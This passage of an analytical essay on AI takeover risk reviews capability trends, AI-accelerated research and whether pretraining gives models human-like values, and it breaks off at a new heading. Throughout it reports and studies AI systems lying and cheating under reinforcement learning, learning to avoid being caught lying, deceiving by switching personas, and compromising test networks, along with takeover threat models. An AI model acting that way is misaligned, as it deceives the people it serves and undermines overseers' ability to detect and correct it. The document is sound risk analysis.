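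The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It reports no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

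Capability may have jumped in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, scored about 12 hours, a pace of one doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been almost zero or very large. METR had too few long tasks to tell, and in May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

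The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

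Whether the trend is smooth also depends on the unit used to measure capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, finds that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. An AI therefore needs only a modest gain in skill to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger gain to raise it from 30 minutes to five hours. The two gains look the same on METR's chart because both multiply the horizon by ten.

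In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

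### Epoch's index and DeepMind's

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model's score uses results from at least four of more than three dozen tests. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

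The uncertainty is small enough to show the trend but too large to show modest jumps. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, scored 147, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, a range equal to almost three months of progress. An index like this also smooths out jumps by design, because a leap on one test barely changes a score that depends on many.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The best-documented break in the record is therefore an increase in the rate of progress, not a sudden jump in capability.

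Google DeepMind's own measurements look smoother still. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

### The abrupt results of 2026

Some individual results from the same period look like jumps. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

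Those two scores alone don't prove a jump, because steady growth in an AI's odds of solving a typical problem could also produce them. If those odds grew by about 60% every month, a score that started at 5% would reach about 26% after four months, 59% after seven, 86% after ten and close to 97.6% after fourteen.

A better candidate for a jump is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better in practice at finding flaws, although the following month Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described signs that AI was finding them at scale. Seven months is a surprise for anyone planning defences, but it is far short of a jump that would leave one project without an equal for years, and it was in a single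 skill.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Mythos Preview did in April. The Astra models had advantages that a real attacker might lack, since nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Their safeguards were also off.

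Compromising a whole network takes many steps, so the table would predict a sudden change on this sort of task. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been only slightly worse at each step, or it might have lacked some skill entirely. Pass rates of zero and 100% fit either account. To tell them apart, testers would need to record how far the earlier model got and what it failed on.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

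Smooth progress could still become much faster if AI does more of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to see whether this was happening there. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

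Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The estimate is fragile, however, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't examine the full case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),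 METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models, which Anthropic's researchers could also see, makes the jump part of a continuing acceleration.

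By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had begun to automate parts of it. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt.

When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less if the other work takes as long as before. Suppose coding is half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research speed could only double unless AI also sped up the other work, such as deciding which experiments to run and waiting for the results. METR found that models design poor tests of AI, which suggests that some of this other work is still hard for them.

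Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He used benchmark scores to extrapolate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, and the result was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of useful work. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which compares scores on similar tests over time, because the pace of progress can double even if every score overstates practical skill.

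DeepMind's position has become harder to interpret. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. This doesn't strictly contradict the October report. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may do much of the work and still only keep progress at its old rate. The situation may also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the report did.

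AI has probably sped up progress on well-defined tasks, at least at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Faster progress widens the gaps between models, though it isn't a sharp jump in itself. If a developer doubles its pace of progress but still finishes a new model every six months, each model will be ahead of the last by what used to be a year's progress.

### What this means for takeover ability

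The difficulty of completing long plans protects humanity from an AI takeover for now, but the table shows that this protection could disappear quickly. An AI that gets 95% of steps right has almost no chance of completing a hundred-step plan, while one that gets 99.9% right would usually succeed. Takeover ability could therefore jump even if every published index rises in a straight line.

Averages can also hide the one skill that is holding an AI back. Suppose a takeover needs five skills, and an AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of four but only a 10% chance at the fifth, perhaps judging how people will react. Its average is 81%, but its chance of succeeding at all five is just under 10%. If the weak skill improves to 90%, the average rises to 97%, while the chance of succeeding at all five rises to 86%. So someone who wants early warning should watch the skills where AI is worst,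 such as those needing judgement, as well as the average.

Repeated attempts would make the rise less sudden. An AI with an 11% chance of completing a ten-step break-in has about a 90% chance of completing it at least once in 20 independent tries, as long as nobody notices the failures. Hidden, repeatable actions can therefore become dangerous well before an AI can do them reliably. A failed open bid for power, however, would alert people and might leave no second chance.

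If task success jumps while the underlying skills improve gradually, developers can still study the goals of a series of slightly weaker models, which they couldn't do if the skills themselves jumped. Someone who expects this pattern should therefore be more worried about ability than the indexes suggest, but has less reason to raise their estimate of motive. For that person, uncertainty about jumps in task success creates only a weak correlation between the two estimates.

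### Why past smoothness may not last

The long trends come almost entirely from large neural networks trained mainly on human text. They are good evidence against frequent jumps among these systems, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of AI that some researchers expect to replace them.

Suppose someone starts out giving equal weight to three possibilities: sharp jumps never happen, they happen about once every three years whatever the method, or they happen only when a new kind of AI arrives. If jumps came once every three years on average, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing none in seven years. The other two possibilities both predict seven smooth years, provided that no new kind of AI appeared in that time. Seven such years would therefore lower the probability of frequent jumps from 33% to about 5%, but raise the probability that jumps come only with a new kind of AI from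 33% to about 48%.

Reasoning models are the closest thing to a recent test of a new method, and they improved over several releases. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, o1 scored 143 in December and o3 scored 147 the following April, so researchers had several models to study along the way. This fits Christiano's argument that poor versions of a technology usually come before good ones. But reasoning models kept most of the earlier approach, including pretraining on human text. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would be a bigger change. A test in *The Epoch Brief* using a complex board game suggests that AI is still poor at this kind of learning, so there is no record yet of what happens when AI becomes good at it.

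## Whether pretraining gives AI human-like values

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before any alignment training. Some researchers find this reassuring, because an AI that learned nearly everything from people may also want roughly what people want. Others think the human influence is shallow, or that it will fade as developers train AI to succeed at tasks by any means that work.

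### Three readings of the claim

"Pretraining gives AI human-like values" can mean that a model understands human values, that it imitates people who have them, or that it has them itself. Suppose an AI that runs a shop's accounts notices that a customer has paid twice. If it understands human values, it can explain why the shop should return the money. If it imitates people, it will probably return the money, because most bookkeepers would. If it has the values, it will return the money even when no bookkeeper has faced a similar situation and keeping the money would help with its task.

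Almost everyone in the debate accepts that models understand human values. This does little to lower an estimate of takeover motive, because an AI can understand values without sharing them. If an AI imitates decent people, the estimate should be lower, but only for as long as the imitation lasts. No human has ever had an AI's opportunity to take over the world, so an AI with that opportunity would have no human behaviour to copy. Predicting its behaviour confidently would require knowing that it holds human values itself, and ordinary tests can't easily distinguish this from good imitation.

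### How imitation produces behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why pretraining might pass on motives together with skills. When the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so what people are observed to do directly becomes the model's behaviour. A person watching a skateboarder, by contrast, learns to predict what skateboarding looks and sounds like, but watching doesn't supply the commands that would move their own legs. A pretrained model also imitates without wanting anything, whereas people imitate others only when they want to, which is why they copy those they admire more than those they despise.

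His account then runs as follows:

1. Human text records behaviour that came from human desires, habits and beliefs.
2. A model that learns to reproduce the behaviour acquires something like those desires, habits and beliefs, because they are what produced it.
3. When the model does something skilful, the main reason is that a person would have done something similar.
4. Kind behaviour in human text is rarely the first stage of a betrayal, so it rarely is in the model either.

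Reinforcement learning on task success has no such human source. If lying to a customer wins the sale, the training strengthens lying. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man named Ahmed queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that people who queue get ice cream, and will join the queue only if it already wants some. It may also work out what Ahmed wants without coming to care about him, just as hunters think about what an animal wants in order to kill it.

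To illustrate how much pretraining contributes, Byrnes guesses at a model's chance of getting a difficult mathematical proof right.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 10 times |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 30 times |

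If the improvement is counted in powers of ten, pretraining supplies about 95% of it. Byrnes's rough figure for current language models is 99%. This way of counting favours pretraining. Someone who needs a proof would care more about the later stages, which raise the success rate from one in a thousand to nearly one in three.

Post-training also affects which behaviours from pretraining remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after pretraining 60% of a model's behaviour is reliably nice, 2% is nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 38% is incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on human feedback removes most of the bad-tempered behaviour, but raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1. Byrnes thinks this roughly describes language models before companies began large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He expects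 such training to lower the ratio, partly because heavy users report that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Better-designed tasks could limit this effect, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

The problem he describes comes from rewarding success alone. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness and fairness instead, good behaviour spread widely. A company could use both kinds of reward, and the result would depend on which had the stronger effect when they conflicted.

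### How the belief bears on ability and motive

Byrnes connects motive to ability in a 2026 dialogue, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and he thinks only two explanations for its success work in practice. Either it imitates skilled people, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them, which he calls consequentialism.

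An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't, but Byrnes thinks it can't get far beyond what people have already done. Consequentialism has no such limit, but it is ruthless by default, because a search for any means to an end will find the nasty ones. An AI whose objective is to make someone happy might drug them, and one that loses points when people catch it lying may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes concludes that language models will either keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or come to rely on consequentialism and lose their human motives. He thinks it more likely that they keep relying on imitation and some other kind of AI reaches superintelligence.

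If he is right, the source of an AI's competence is a shared crux. Suppose a person thinks future AI is equally likely to get its competence mainly from imitation or mainly from reinforcement learning. If it comes from imitation, they put the chance of takeover ability at 30% and of takeover motive at 10%. If it comes from reinforcement learning, they put the chances at 80% and 50%. The chance of both ability and motive is then 21.5%, compared with 16.5% from multiplying the averages of 55% and 30%.

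The estimate is 30% rather than lower because human-level skill might be enough for a takeover. A company could run a million copies of an AI that was as good as a competent person at every job, and the copies would work day and night without pay and share what they learned. Even if imitation limited how clever each copy was, it might not limit what they could do together.

### Mathematics beyond the human record

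If imitation keeps AI close to what people have done, language models that rely on it shouldn't solve problems that nobody whose work they read could solve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs and announced on 21 November that every step was valid.

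Claude had no existing proof to copy, but it worked with a mathematician, Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with a simpler case, then moving to one that seemed to let two ideas combine. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial. The proof doesn't look like anything a person would write. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

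One explanation is that imitation can produce more capable AI than Byrnes thought. A commenter on his dialogue argues that people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would too. In that case, someone using the earlier figures might raise the chance of ability under imitation from 30% to 70%. The chance of both ability and motive would rise from 21.5% to 23.5%. Multiplying the average chances of each would now give 22.5%, so most of the correlation would disappear.

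Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have supplied the skill that pretraining could not. That would be a reason to expect more of AI's future competence to come from reinforcement learning. If the person's probability for that world rose from 50% to 75%, the chance of both ability and motive would rise to about 31%. The same proof can therefore raise the person's risk estimate by two percentage points or by more than nine, depending on how Claude gained the ability to help find it.

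Byrnes sets a harder test in the comments on his dialogue. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have built new sciences and technologies, as humanity did. He thinks current kinds of language model could never do this. He argues that something would have to judge new ideas by their results to decide which were worth keeping, and that over the centuries these judgements would come to matter more than anything the models had learned in pretraining.

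The Riemann proof doesn't pass this test, because Alpöge helped choose the direction and Lean could reject faulty steps. It does show that language models can go beyond human knowledge when people and software help them sort good ideas from bad.

The commenter also pointed out that people sealed in the same world would judge ideas by results too, but wouldn't all become ruthless, because they have social instincts. An AI that had picked up something like those instincts from human text might keep them while it learned. If it did, it would have great ability without much motive to take over, a combination that Byrnes's two options leave out. Byrnes doubts that language models can imitate the way people learn. He thinks a model that had read the diaries of a thousand people studying a new branch of mathematics would know the subject and the usual beginners' mistakes, but wouldn't have learned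 how to master a different subject. The commenter thought that AI could probably learn to do this, but that developers would probably accidentally make it ruthless in the process.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers can test what reinforcement learning adds by giving a model many tries at each problem before and after training. If the model from before training can solve the same problems given enough tries, the training has mostly made it more reliable. For example, a model with a 0.1% chance of finding a proof on each try has about a 63% chance of finding it within a thousand tries.

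In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, giving each model eight tries at every physics or mathematics problem. Solving problems that the earlier version got wrong on all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score. Even that figure may overstate the new ability, since eight tries would usually miss a proof that the earlier version found once in a thousand. On closer examination of 144 physics problems that only the later version had solved, 3.5% of these successes held up. Most of the improvement came from finishing before the length limit or from getting answers right more often.

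Other experiments have found larger additions. *KARL* (2026) describes an AI agent that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, did better with the best of two tries than the original model did with the best of 16. *AuXSpec* (2026) studies models that write precise descriptions of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, a model solved 33 of 300 problems that its predecessor couldn't solve in 256 tries. The predecessor solved only one that the new model couldn't.

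The results may differ partly because the models had been trained differently before reinforcement learning. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model increased the share of school mathematics problems it could solve within 32 tries. When the model had first trained on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable. Yang's models had all learned to reason at length beforehand, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. But earlier training can't fully explain the difference, because the AuXSpec model had also already been fine-tuned.

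Training that only makes an AI more reliable can still greatly increase its ability to take over, because small gains on each step make a long plan much more likely to succeed. An AI may have learned every step from people and still carry out a plan that nobody has managed. This weakens the case that imitating people keeps an AI's ability near the human level, but its motives could still remain human-like.

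These experiments used much smaller models than the one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and probably far less reinforcement learning. They show that reliability can explain large gains, but not that it explains the most impressive ones.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more detailed theory of how human motives could survive post-training. In their view, a pretrained model can simulate many different characters, because predicting a novel or an online argument requires some understanding of what each person wants. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, which users mostly interact with. Whether the AI would try to take over depends largely on what that character is like.

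The theory explains emergent misalignment as a change of character, since someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways. It also explains behaviour that developers had no reason to train. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover.

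Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. Researchers have found patterns that appear when a model reads about secretive or flattering people, and strengthening those patterns makes the assistant secretive or flattering. A pattern that marks the assistant's identity also exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In one comparison, under 1% of the patterns identified were specific to the post-trained model. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, so researchers could be overlooking new ones.

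The theory is reassuring only if the network has no goals beyond the character's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether it does. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and the assistant is a mask. At the other, the network has no goals and just runs the character, as a computer runs a program. On an intermediate view, the network might learn simple ways of switching between characters, which could amount to a goal that none of the characters has.

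For example, suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. If it switches to Bob, the AI deceives people although neither character is dishonest, and even a careful study of Alice's values would not reveal the deception.

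An experiment with coin flips shows that post-training also affects what a model writes for characters other than the assistant. Researchers wrote a message in a user's voice in which heads would give the model a task it liked, about dice, and tails would give it one it disliked, about poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave each result about half the time. Post-training may have given the assistant's preferences to other characters too, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

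Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less accurate as companies do more post-training. AI that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone had no human characters to draw on, yet became very good at pursuing a goal. But Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Changing what models read about AI

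If an AI gets its character from its training text, different text should produce a different character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a small model from scratch. For two versions, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems faced a temptation. The systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. For a third version, the researchers removed most writing about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, including some that the invented documents didn't cover.

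| Pretraining text | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made bad choices 34% of the time in the scenarios the documents covered, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognize bad behaviour, which post-training could then target more easily.

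The test only asked models to pick one of two answers, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to fill these gaps. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on the good or the bad documents, then gave it reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and other reasoning. The models still differed on the multiple-choice questions, though by less. Models trained on good documents, bad ones or neither showed no significant difference overall when tested as agents, for example on whether they secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible programming tasks.

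Later training can also override a motive that a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on many documents about a charter of fairness rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the model endorsed the charter about as much as before.

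In an experiment with another model, the documents had much less effect when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, so it could evidently still recall the rules even though they no longer determined its choices.

These results make it doubtful that a small amount of training text can give an AI lasting values. They are weaker evidence about values that appear throughout human writing. Baines and colleagues' charter was new to the model and appeared only in documents written for the experiment, whereas pretraining text shows people keeping promises and helping strangers in many ordinary situations. Values learned that way may be harder to change, but this is difficult to test because experimenters can't easily remove them from the text.

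The text a model is trained on also affects how well its behaviour survives later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to teach two models a task unrelated to safety, finding the largest number that divides two others. Both models learned the arithmetic equally well. But the share of requests they correctly refused fell by 16.9 percentage points in the model whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text, and by only 6.1 points in the model whose pretraining had ended with safety material. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

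### How much of the pretrained model survives

A more direct approach is to measure how much post-training changes a pretrained model. The changes to the model's weights are widespread but mostly small. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-training altered all 291 groups of weights in one of Meta's Llama models. The average change, relative to the size of the weights, ranged from 0.6% in a Mistral model to between 11% and 16% in some other Llama models.

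A small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour, just as adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract. Some researchers have argued that post-training is superficial because it hardly affects a measure of how varied the patterns in the weights are. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows that random changes of the same size hardly affect this measure either, even though they could ruin a model. The measure therefore can't show whether post-training is superficial.

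In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected about 26 million responses that 208,021 people had given in psychology experiments and tested how well models predicted them. Post-trained models almost always predicted the responses less accurately than the pretrained models they came from. The average difference was small, at 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason, but it has grown. For the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

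This is the direction Byrnes's account predicts, but it is weak evidence about motives. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people make characteristic mistakes. An AI that stops making human errors in logic becomes less human-like without caring any less about people. Not all post-training has this effect, either. Binz and colleagues found that training a model on some of the psychology experiments also made it better at predicting people's behavior in new ones.

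### Why human-like motives might not be safe

Even if human motives do survive, they include a desire for power. Most people never get a realistic chance to rule a country, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with one. Unlike a person, an AI would also have copies. If one person in a hundred would seize absolute power given the chance, the other 99 can often stop them. But if a company runs a million copies of one character and that character would seize power, there may be no dissenting copies to stop the rest.

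Human writing also contains villains, including machines such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. Marks and colleagues note that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips. They also think a model could portray an assistant that resents people for mistreating it, whether or not the AI has real feelings.

An AI that imitates people well might become dangerous because of the story it is continuing, even if the character it plays starts out kind. A model trained on many novels could continue its own conversations as if they were the opening chapters of one in which a kind assistant gradually becomes corrupt. Early tests would find no bad intentions because the assistant would not yet have any. This is speculative, but it could happen without any further training.

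*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that current assistants are human-like characters but expects that relying on such characters to make superintelligent AI safe will fail. No text describes a real superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its character would behave. That extrapolation might not match what people would want after careful thought.

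But human-like motives have one advantage for safety. Marks and colleagues expect the dangerous motives to be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Human text is full of examples, which researchers can use to find the same traits inside a model. If this works, developers would be more likely to catch an AI that was planning a takeover, which would make a takeover harder to carry out. Believing that pretraining gives AI human-like values could therefore also lower estimates of takeover ability, even if imitating humans doesn't limit an AI's skill.

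### The case for alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have alien motives that people could neither predict nor recognize. As Collier summarizes their argument, an AI that developers grow without understanding it will end up with strange purposes, and a world of flourishing people won't be the most efficient way to achieve them. In their view, the AI could get rid of people without hating them, because it would care as little about their flourishing as people care about whether their houses contain a prime number of stones.

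Collier replies that training AI on human text could just as well make its values human. The failures so far have had understandable motives. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people talking, which makes money for the company. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of strangeness is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Jealousy is a familiar human emotion, and hostility of that kind had become very rare by 2025, when Collier was writing.

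She also points out that Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people would write AI by hand, so his conclusion can't depend on the fact that developers now grow it. If the claim is that superintelligence will be so different that evidence from current models is irrelevant, then the strange behaviour of those models can't be evidence for alien values either.

But her two examples support different conclusions. Sydney behaved like a character from a bad novel, which fits imitation well. Flattery is understandable mainly because we know what the training rewarded. We can understand why a chess program sacrifices its queen in the same way, and nobody concludes that the program has human motives. Cheating on programming tests is ambiguous, because a person facing a deadline might do it, and so would any system that got points for passing.

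Human-like behaviour that lowers an AI's reward is better evidence that the AI's motives come from people. Marks and colleagues give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expresses panic when playing Pokémon and seems to make worse decisions when it does. Training for success would not favour such panic, so it probably came from human text. If Byrnes is right, such traits should fade as companies do more reinforcement learning on task success, and scruples that get in the way of success could fade for the same reason.

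## How the answers combine into whole views of AI risk

People who expect AI capability to jump may also expect an AI's values to fail in new situations, and may doubt that it will keep any human motives it picked up in pretraining. A worldview is a set of such answers that one person or group tends to hold together. In some worldviews, a single belief leads to most of the others. The clearest example comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, who expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns the way a human brain does, not from language models. He concludes from this that takeover ability will rise suddenly and that the AI will have a ruthless motive to take over.

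### From a new kind of AI to a sudden takeoff

Byrnes (2025) concludes in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a fairly simple method of learning that works in any field, and that nobody has found it yet. His argument starts from the human brain. He describes its outer layer, the cortex, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets with almost the same brain that their ancestors had on the African savannah. In his view, language models lack this method of learning and compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

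His argument for a sudden takeoff has five steps:

1. The new method needs very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch.
2. Early versions look useless. They don't get a head start by copying human text, so for a long time they do nothing that language models can't do better, and hardly anyone notices them.
3. A version that does something impressive is almost finished. Byrnes thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would already have stopped the AI from getting that far. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research to remain, taking two years at most. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, puts millions of person-years in the same gap.
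4. The AI soon far exceeds people, because developers can enlarge it, speed it up and copy it. Byrnes pictures a million fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.
5. It appears in a world much like today's, probably before anyone has put it to work, and nothing else can match it.

This takeoff doesn't need AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of progress is the effort people put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think the difficulty will rise but the effort will rise faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone finds the right method, so the same effort will achieve far more.

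If Byrnes is right, many of the usual defences would do little. Tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI, so governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres. Weaker AI systems might remove some of the easy ways to gain power, for example by securing computers that a hostile AI could have hacked, but Byrnes expects a much smarter AI to find many that they missed. He also doesn't think an AI would spare people because it needed them to run power stations and chip factories, since he believes it could learn to manage without people after very little preparation.

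The brain shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but Byrnes's full conclusion also depends on three claims that the brain doesn't establish: that the algorithm could run on a computer without much processing power, that early versions would be useless, and that the last stage of research would be short. If the new AI required a giant data centre, for instance, it might still improve suddenly, but only a few companies could build it, and governments could see where.

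### From the same premise to ruthless motives

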